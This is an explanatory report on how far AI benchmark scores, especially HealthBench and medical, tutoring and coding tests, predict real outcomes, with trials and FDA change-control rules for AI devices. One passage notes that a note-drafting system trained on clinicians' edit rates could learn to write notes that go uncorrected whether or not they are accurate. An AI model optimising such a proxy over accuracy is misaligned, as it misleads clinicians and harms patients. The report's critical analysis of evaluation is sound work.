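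OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives later scores for all the versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard is a selection of difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
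| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

These scores are corrected for length, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so its uncorrected score of 68.2 fell by (1,185 / 500) × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points. The correction is sensible, but it shows how a developer could raise a score without giving better advice.

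### What the score leaves out

HealthBench supplies the user's side of the conversation in advance. A real user may leave out the symptom that matters, stop reading before the important sentence, or understand the advice and ignore it. The benchmark ends with the reply, so its score does not depend on whether the user saw a doctor or got better.

Better advice may make little difference if the main problem is that users don't mention the crucial symptom. Suppose 60% of users mention it, the assistant gives the right advice to 90% of those, and half of the people who get that advice follow it. Then 27% of all users (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5) do the right thing because of the assistant. A better model that gives the right advice 95% of the time would raise the figure only to 28.5%. Getting 70% of users to mention the symptom would raise it to 31.5%, even with the old model.

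Health benchmarks also systematically omit some of the situations most likely to lead to harm, according to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026). These include mental health crises in conversation, chronic disease management and the care of vulnerable people.

The score can even miss dangerous mistakes in the reply itself. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 500 HealthBench questions, then used another model to insert a single medical error into copies of the answers. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered answers, and about 80% of their reviews found that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Farrow and colleagues then graded both versions with HealthBench's criteria.

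The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half, the original answer beat the altered one 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring. HealthBench Professional did little better than chance, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, while HealthBench has eleven. The criteria were best at catching errors that a physician had anticipated. Wrong doses were among the hardest errors to catch, although the reviewers readily agreed that they mattered. A criterion that gives points for naming the right drug is still met if the dose is a hundred times too high.

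Farrow and colleagues planted these errors, so their study does not show how often models make them. It does show that a good HealthBench score is weak evidence that a model avoids them. They also checked each claim in an answer against search results, which caught about 78% of the errors in a set of pairs that HealthBench had scored as ties. But the same check flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flags were correct.

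### Contamination, saturation and training toward the test

A benchmark can also become less informative as it gets older. Its questions, or discussions of the answers, can get into the text a model is trained on, which is called contamination. The model can then do well by remembering the answers. HealthBench is public, so outsiders cannot easily rule out contamination. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI lists contamination among the problems with public tests, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

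A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the highest achievable level that they no longer separate better models from worse ones. HealthBench Consensus is an obvious case, since all five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 95.1 and 95.6. The original HealthBench may be another, even though its scores are below 60. OpenAI believes the benchmark is approaching a "noise ceiling", which presumably means that disagreement among physicians and grading mistakes now hide most real differences. OpenAI therefore recommends HealthBench Professional, and reports that gains on it have been much better at predicting gains on its private tests. This is useful evidence against contamination, but it doesn't show that the gains predict outcomes, because the private tests are also benchmarks.

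Training toward a benchmark can make its scores misleading even if the model has never seen the questions. Developers can write criteria like the benchmark's for other questions and reward the model during training for meeting them. Farrow and colleagues describe two projects that raised HealthBench scores this way, and cite other research in which such training made answers more complete but less accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target.

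The trial-level test has the same weakness. Its line describes the products in past trials, so it may not apply to a product that raises the score in a new way. For the same reason, a surrogate that works for one type of drug may fail for another.

### When a benchmark is enough

Some outputs are the outcome the user wants. If a clinic needs blood test results converted from one unit to another, a program that converts every value correctly has done the job, and a trial would add little. The same is true of UpDoc's dose calculator if the question is only whether it follows the doctor's rules. A benchmark can settle such questions if its tasks resemble the real ones and its answers can be scored reliably.

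Medical notes are a less clear case. *KnowBench* (2026), from a company that sells software for drafting notes, measures how much of each draft clinicians leave unchanged when they sign it. The score was 97.99% across more than a million patient visits. Since these were real notes rather than a fixed set of test tasks, the measure is closer to the outcome than most benchmarks. It is probably a good measure if the aim is to save clinicians work, but it is a much worse measure of accuracy, because a tired clinician who signs without reading also leaves the draft unchanged. The company uses the same measurement to train its system, so the system could learn to write notes that clinicians are less likely to correct, whether or not the notes are accurate.

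A benchmark can also be enough when trials have already established the steps between the benchmark result and the outcome. Doctors have good evidence that treating certain eye damage from diabetes preserves sight. If a program finds that damage in photographs of ordinary patients' eyes as reliably as specialists do, a trial that tracked whether patients went blind would mostly repeat what doctors already know. The clinic would still have to check that patients turned up for treatment. AmeriHealth complained that, for the autism program Canvas Dx, nobody had established the steps between the program's result and the outcome for patients.

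Low benchmark scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If an assistant repeatedly tells people with signs of a stroke to wait until morning, we can conclude that it isn't ready without running a trial.

A more general argument for accepting imperfect surrogates is that people go without useful products while researchers wait for outcomes. Weir and Taylor recommend granting provisional access based on surrogates more often, followed by a trial that measures the outcome. This is a reasonable compromise if somebody makes sure the trial happens. But many drugs the FDA approved early based on surrogates never reached full approval, as *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out.

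### What would validate a health benchmark

Validating HealthBench as a surrogate would take randomized trials, perhaps twenty or more, each comparing two assistants with different scores. All the trials would need to measure the same outcome, such as whether people with urgent symptoms got care in time. The assistants should come from several developers and include some whose scores rose because they were trained toward the test. Researchers could then fit the line, calculate the threshold and check the predictions against trials they had left out.

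No published study appears to have done this for a health benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address how their scores relate to clinical performance. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports that developers in other fields, including education and software, also rarely check benchmarks against results in use.

A few benchmarks use real patients' outcomes to decide which answers are correct. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) found only 16 reusable ones about treatment among 4,609 candidates. They improve on exam questions, but they test whether a model can tell which treatment worked for past patients, not whether people who consult the model do better.

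OpenAI has come closer than most developers to measuring what happens when people use its models. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians preferred answers from the company's GPT-5.5 Instant model to answers from other physicians, and that the share of health answers in ordinary use with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Both results concern the quality of the answers and don't show what happened to users' health.

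The company probably has enough users to find out. It says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. A trial needs about 1,600 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1, so twenty comparisons would need about 64,000 people with complete results, or roughly 0.03% of those users. The five models in its September comparison differed by up to 13 points on HealthBench Professional, which is a wide enough range to start with. It would be harder to get users to take part and to report honestly, some weeks later, what they did and how they were.

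## Studies that set AI test scores beside real outcomes

Nobody has run the twenty or so trials that would validate a health benchmark, but several research teams have compared AI test scores with what happens when people use the AI. Many of these studies used models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much better, so the older figures are mostly of historical interest.

### Members of the public with medical scenarios

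Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether people could get the right answer from a model capable of giving it. Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the study, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026). The 1,298 participants had to say what was probably wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

The team randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any other method, and most chose a search engine. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The figures below come from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, with more exact ones from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026).

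| Who answered | Named the right condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | Just over 56% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| People using other methods | Over 40% | Similar to people using a model |

People with a model therefore did worse at naming the condition than people without one, although the models alone were nearly perfect.

The second column matters more for health, because a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease. The models did much worse here, recommending the wrong action over 40% of the time even when given the full scenario. If every participant had described the case perfectly and followed the model's advice, the share choosing the right action would have risen only from about 44% to 56%.

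The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three ways information was lost. Participants often didn't know which facts the model needed. Small differences in their wording led to very different answers. Many replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants could not tell them apart. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

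In one scenario, two people told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and the model recommended emergency care. The other called it a terrible headache, and the model suggested it could be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Bean told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences" (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026).

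But the word "suddenly" matters, because doctors treat a sudden, severe headache as a warning sign. A doctor who heard only about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would have asked how the headache started, and GPT-4o's main failure was that it gave advice without asking.

The participants were acting out a written case. A real patient knows more about their symptoms than a scenario can include and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

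### What newer models change

Bean's trial used models that were current in late 2024. No published trial appears to have repeated it with 2026 models, though several studies have tested parts of the problem.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave four scripted cases to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each case began with a vague message. In one, a vomiting patient suggested food poisoning as the cause, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping an insulin shot, which can be life-threatening. Nine of the twelve first replies offered home care before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, none of the models first asked about long-term illness or regular medicines.

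The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, challenge risky plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the twelve first replies gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines. Even without it, the models objected eight of the nine times a patient proposed something dangerous. The study used only four cases, each run once per condition, so it can't establish how often the problem occurs. The results suggest that the problem still occurs in newer models and that developers can fix part of it with little effort.

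A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of asking five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, how urgently a patient needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time when they had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions first, and 70.1% of the time when the questions and answers were more natural. The newer GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.5%.

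Users' own knowledge probably matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial in which 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know better than most people which symptoms to report. But they were also given the facts of each case in writing, so the trial did not test whether they could get the right facts from a patient.

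The largest recent study of real users is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults through its health app. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an assistant designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the assistants' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. The assistants' users were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

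This study's design is close to right for validating a test, because it compares AI products with one another instead of comparing AI with nothing. But the researchers surveyed users immediately after the conversation. They could have learned more by checking whether patients raised their main concern at the appointment, and whether the doctor changed anything as a result.

### AI Consult in Kenya

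A clinician who uses AI can supply the medical knowledge that Bean's participants lacked. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested this with a program called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o in the background. A green mark means the model flagged no concerns, a yellow mark comes with advice the officer may ignore, and a red mark opens a warning the officer must read before continuing. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is of little use once the officer has explained the plan to the patient.

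*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. The researchers, several of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, had independent physicians check the visit records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

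Patients' own reports differed much less between the two groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The reviewing physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written. If a clinician asked about a cough but didn't record it, a physician might count that as an error in taking the patient's history, the category where errors fell most, by 32%. AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be an improvement in record-keeping.

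The same visits are also a reason for caution about automatic grading. GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, estimated a 22% reduction in treatment errors, well above the physicians' estimate of 13%.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at the same clinics, again with GPT-4o (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the primary endpoint, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

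Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction of the difference probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another contributed 24 control patients and 329 AI patients. The adjusted comparison is fairer, but its result is still compatible with no benefit. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

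Reviewers again preferred the AI group's records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of their judging the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI (1.25 to 2.34), and the result for diagnosis was similar. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, including antibiotic prescriptions for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

The officers' response to the advice may explain part of this gap. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. But officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

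The trial was also too small to settle the question. Most patients recovered whether or not the officer had AI, which left little room for improvement. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients per group, even if outcomes were no more alike among patients who saw the same officer than among those who saw different officers. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

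Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), one clinician said that without the program she would have sent home a child who may need surgery and whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed. Catching a chronic illness could greatly benefit the child, but missing it would not necessarily cause a treatment failure within two weeks. A memorable case is still weak evidence, because clinicians may not notice when the program's advice is wrong.

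One measurable benefit was a drop in antibiotic spending of $0.15 per patient (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the model cost $0.04. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the running cost excludes building and maintaining the program.

### Nigeria: reviewers who had met the patient

Abaluck and colleagues directly tested whether reviewers overvalue a well-written record. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) covers 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which had used AI.

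The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the feedback improved care in 95% of encounters. But the physicians found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that rate by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 4). The revised plans omitted slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more tests of little use.

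Three academic doctors who had not met the patients also reviewed the plans for 59 of them. They judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with errors by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was not significant.

Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reviewers who see only the notes cannot tell what a health worker failed to notice or write down, so a consistent plan based on an incomplete examination may look good to them. The other is that the disagreement mostly concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risks the academic doctors may have understood better.

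Laboratory tests support the first explanation, at least in part. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for the other two conditions that did. They did not find significantly more patients with any of the three conditions.

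Missing information was only one of the problems. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and physicians. Health workers were also little better than chance at picking the recommendations that would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

No patient received treatment based on the AI's advice, so the study could not measure health outcomes. But it weakens the case for using ratings of written notes as a surrogate for those outcomes. Such ratings were the strongest results in both Kenyan studies.

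### Simulated cases: Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has some of the highest scores of any medical AI. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), King and Nori reported that it solved up to 85% of difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The physicians had to work without the colleagues and textbooks they would normally consult.

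In the version that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, physicians could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the same journal, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The advantage is smaller than in 2025 but still very large, and it is no longer limited to unusual diseases.

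Testing a system on simulated patients is better than giving it a multiple-choice exam because the system has to decide what to ask. But the test omits patients who forget a symptom, refuse a scan or leave before the results arrive. In Bean's trial, the models were much less accurate when real people had to supply the facts.

The difficult journal cases also overrepresent serious disease. A system that has learned to look for rare diagnoses might order too many tests for ordinary patients, most of whom have something minor. The emergency cases reduce this concern, but only a trial in a clinic can show how many healthy people the system would send for unnecessary scans or biopsies.

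No one received treatment in Microsoft's simulation. A faster diagnosis is worth much more to a patient with a treatable infection than to one whose disease has no treatment. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, states in its supplement that most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated or written cases, which cannot establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Microsoft's results are a strong reason to run a trial in real care, perhaps one that measures the time to correct treatment and the number of unnecessary procedures.

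### Limbic: skill in a therapy session

Limbic, the company behind the telephone therapist Unpacked, tested the quality of its AI's therapy. The study, by Rollwage and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026, and Limbic summarizes it in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. Each of 227 people had one unscripted session with a licensed human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model with Limbic's added software for clinical reasoning. The models were versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, so they were not the latest when the results came out.

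Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers skills such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and choosing suitable techniques. The company reports that its system reached and exceeded the highest levels of human performance.

That result is impressive, and the blinded ratings make it more credible than a survey of satisfied users. But a single session cannot show whether someone recovers. Cognitive behavioural therapy depends partly on what patients do between sessions, such as facing something they have avoided. Even for human therapists, research has generally found only a weak link between rated skill and patients' improvement.

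In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to use either an earlier Limbic generative AI app or digital workbooks for six weeks. People used the app 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long, but it was only as effective as the workbooks. The trial was designed mainly to show that the app was no worse, and the product has changed since, so the newer system may do better.

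The company also analysed 19,674 transcripts from nearly 9,000 users in ordinary service. Users with the most exposure to its software had a recovery rate of 51.7%, according to City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. Nobody randomly assigned the amount of exposure, so the Therabot trial is better evidence on recovery, despite the faults of its waiting list.

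### Three trials of AI tutors

Education researchers can measure outcomes more easily than doctors can, because schools already test their pupils. Three randomized trials in 2026 had quite different results.

In Sierra Leone, Google and the education organization Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini assistant meant to lead students towards an answer. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 maths classrooms, half of which used Gemini. Teachers in those classrooms were to include it in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, about 12 hours in total. Their students' maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than scores in the control classrooms (p = 0.029).

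That is a large gain for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates it to more than a year of typical progress and notes that stronger students gained most. But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be much smaller. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 with complete results.

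About 69% of the students engaged with Guided Learning. If the others gained nothing from it, the effect on those who engaged was about 0.258 / 0.69 = 0.37. That assumption is doubtful in a classroom, because students help each other and a teacher may explain better after seeing Gemini's approach.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the exercise website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Randomly assigned students used the website and tutor during their daily remedial maths sessions. The tutor was set up to coach students rather than give them answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 for students who participated actively all year.

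These gains are similar to those from practice on Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added very little. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but LA School Report quotes the researchers as saying that "engagement was thin". It also describes another tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in another, although schools expected them to complete two half-hour sessions. Such low use limits how much a tutor can help, even if it scores well on a maths benchmark.

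The third trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), studied 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves, though grades alone can't show why they fell.

The three trials differed in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee had to decide to ask for help. This difference seems a more likely explanation than the quality of the models, since current assistants can easily solve middle-school maths problems. Nobody could have predicted from a benchmark of mathematical ability that one trial would find a large gain and another a loss.

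### Software developers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested AI assistants on paid work from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that did well on coding benchmarks at the time.

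The developers expected AI to save them about 24% of their time. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%. Many of the tasks were in large projects, where the models lacked the developers' thorough knowledge of the project. The developers also had to check and tidy the code until it met their project's standards, whereas benchmark tasks have a clear pass mark.

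That result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger study with newer tools that could carry out several steps on their own, and it eventually collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first study (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (from 15% less to 9% more).

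METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers would not join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

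A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. All ten would take 27.6 hours with AI instead of 40, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

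The same problem could affect any trial that takes an assistant away from people who already rely on it, because those who benefit most have the strongest reason to refuse to take part. Higher pay and shorter trials would help, and METR is considering both.

Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's own estimates, which differed from measured results in the first trial. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group (METR, 2026). AI very probably speeds up many developers now, but their own estimates are a poor guide to how much.

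### Where tests and outcomes agreed

Test results and outcomes agreed best when the outcome closely resembled the test. Models do well on written medical cases, and medical students did much better on such cases when they had a model to use. In Google's visit-preparation study, users felt better prepared with the products that clinicians rated more highly, though feeling better prepared is not the same as being healthier.

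Test scores and real outcomes differed most clearly when people had to supply the facts to the AI, as in Bean's trial, or when reviewers judged a plan from notes alone, as in Nigeria. They also differed in METR's first trial, where the work included things that benchmarks leave out.

Nearly all of these studies compared using AI with not using it, so they can show that a high score does not guarantee a benefit, but not whether people would gain more from a higher-scoring assistant.

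| Study and AI used | Test result or rating | Outcome result | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean's trial; GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, 2024 | Models alone named 94.9% of conditions | Users named under 34.5%, fewer than the control group | No |
| Korom and colleagues; GPT-4o, 2025 | 13% fewer treatment errors in records | 3.8% v 4.3% of patients not feeling better, not significant | Cannot tell; the difference in outcome was too small to detect |
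| Agweyu and colleagues; GPT-4o, 2025 | Plans more often judged appropriate | Odds ratio for treatment failure 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Cannot tell; a modest benefit is possible |
| Abaluck and colleagues; language model, 2025 | Academic reviewers found 15.8 points fewer plans with errors | Little change by on-site physicians' ratings or laboratory tests; health not measured | No, for quality of care |
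| Microsoft's MAI-DxO, 2026 | 83% v 36% for physicians on very hard cases | None measured | Cannot tell |
| Rollwage and colleagues; GPT-4 and other models with Limbic's software | Rated at or above the best human therapists | None measured in the randomized study | Cannot tell |
| Google; Gemini in Sierra Leone, 2025 | No matching test score | Maths scores up 0.258 standard deviations | Cannot tell |
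| Oreopoulos and Low; Khanmigo, 2024 to 2026 | No matching test score | Up 0.06 to 0.08 a year, similar to practice without AI | Cannot tell |
| Liu and colleagues; university AI tutor, 2026 | No matching test score | Final grades down 0.37 | Cannot tell |
| METR's first trial; mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Strong scores on coding benchmarks | Tasks took 19% longer | No |
| METR's follow-up; newer coding tools, from August 2025 | Better models than in the first trial | 18% and 4% less time, neither significant | Cannot tell; developers held back tasks |

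## Evidence for software that changes after it is tested

When the FDA cleared Somryst in March 2020, one of the two trials supporting the clearance was about eight and a half years old. Its age probably did little to weaken the evidence, because Pear had kept the same insomnia course and advice about restricting time in bed does not go out of date quickly. AI assistants change much faster. The Oxford trial of medical advice used models released in the spring of 2024, and the developers of those models had released much better ones by the time the results appeared in 2026.

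Suppose a trial takes three months to recruit people, three to follow them and two to analyse the results. If the developer replaces the model every four months, the results will arrive just as the third version does, and some participants will have switched versions partway through.

The company that sells a product may not control when it changes, because many companies build on a model that another company runs. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) covers this problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of change the FDA has in mind: updates the maker chooses, gradual evolution of the model itself, and updates by the model's supplier. The maker can also change the product without changing the model, for example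 by rewriting the prompt (the model's standing instructions) or the safety filters.

Models that keep learning while people use them are the hardest to test, but they are not yet the main problem. According to Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, the FDA had authorized no such device as of November 2024. If a model changes only between releases, researchers can at least record which version each person used.

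### Change control plans

A predetermined change control plan describes how a maker intends to modify a device after it goes on sale. The maker submits the plan with its application, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

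Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will test each one and what counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. The changes must leave the device within its intended use.

UpDoc has a plan of this kind, which requires the dosing logic to stay fixed. The following invented example is for a similar insulin app, in which a language model picks out glucose readings from conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

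| Later change | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Show with 95% confidence that it records fewer than 0.5% of readings wrongly, and that it recognizes every warning symptom in a fixed set of conversations |
| Reworded prompt | Pass the same tests |
| Spanish version | Apply to the FDA again, because this plan covers only English |
| Language model chooses the dose | Apply to the FDA again, with new evidence |

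The first test is easy to run. If the new model makes no errors in *n* readings, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, so 600 readings without an error would be enough to meet a limit of 0.5%. A single error would raise the number needed to about 950. Choosing 0.5% is a judgement about risk. At that rate, a patient who reports one reading a day would have almost two recorded wrongly each year.

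A plan for changing software after testing works best when the maker can predict what might go wrong. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has not discussed how makers of generative products should write the design requirements that determine the pass marks. Writing these requirements is fairly simple for glucose readings and much harder for a therapy chatbot, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a good enough reply.

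The FDA has not decided which changes to a generative product should need its authorization. Arnold & Porter describe a range of options, from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorization before each change, with a change control plan in between.

### When the supplier changes the model

A maker can reduce the risk of unexpected model changes through its contract with the supplier. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps the product on one fixed version of the model until the maker chooses to switch. Pinning gives the maker time to test a replacement, but usually not long, since suppliers eventually retire old models.

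In 2024 the consultancy also proposed running the same test every night to detect changes that a supplier had not announced. An unchanged language model can answer the same question differently on two nights, so the maker first has to learn how much the score normally varies.

The FDA is asking for comments on both contracts and technical controls. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file on each model, which device makers could cite in their applications. The file might include a commitment to notify device makers of updates. The agency acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A contract is probably more dependable because the device maker can enforce it, though a small company may have little bargaining power with a large AI developer.

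None of this applies to general AI assistants that aren't regulated as medical devices. Their developers can replace the model without getting the FDA's permission or notifying it.

### Repeating the benchmarks

The simplest check after an update is re-benchmarking, in which the maker repeats its pre-launch tests and compares the results with the old thresholds. Under the approach the FDA is considering, makers would do this on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They would test the whole product as users receive it, because a new model can respond differently to the same prompt and filters.

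Rerunning a benchmark after an update is a good way to find lost abilities, provided the maker scores each one separately. Suppose an update raises a product's correct answers from 900 to 920 on 1,000 test cases, but lowers them from 48 to 42 on the 50 of those cases that have an urgent warning sign. The overall score would hide the fact that the product has become more dangerous.

Makers can also make a test less reliable by using it too often. If a company tries twenty prompts on the same cases and keeps the one with the highest score, part of the gain will be due to luck. The FDA has asked whether independent organizations could keep hidden test cases, which would help prevent this.

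Re-benchmarking after a change of model could resemble Limbic's study of therapy skills, which put the same clinical reasoning software around four language models. Before replacing one of these models with another, Limbic could repeat the clinicians' blinded ratings to check that the software was still as good at setting an agenda and choosing techniques with the new model.

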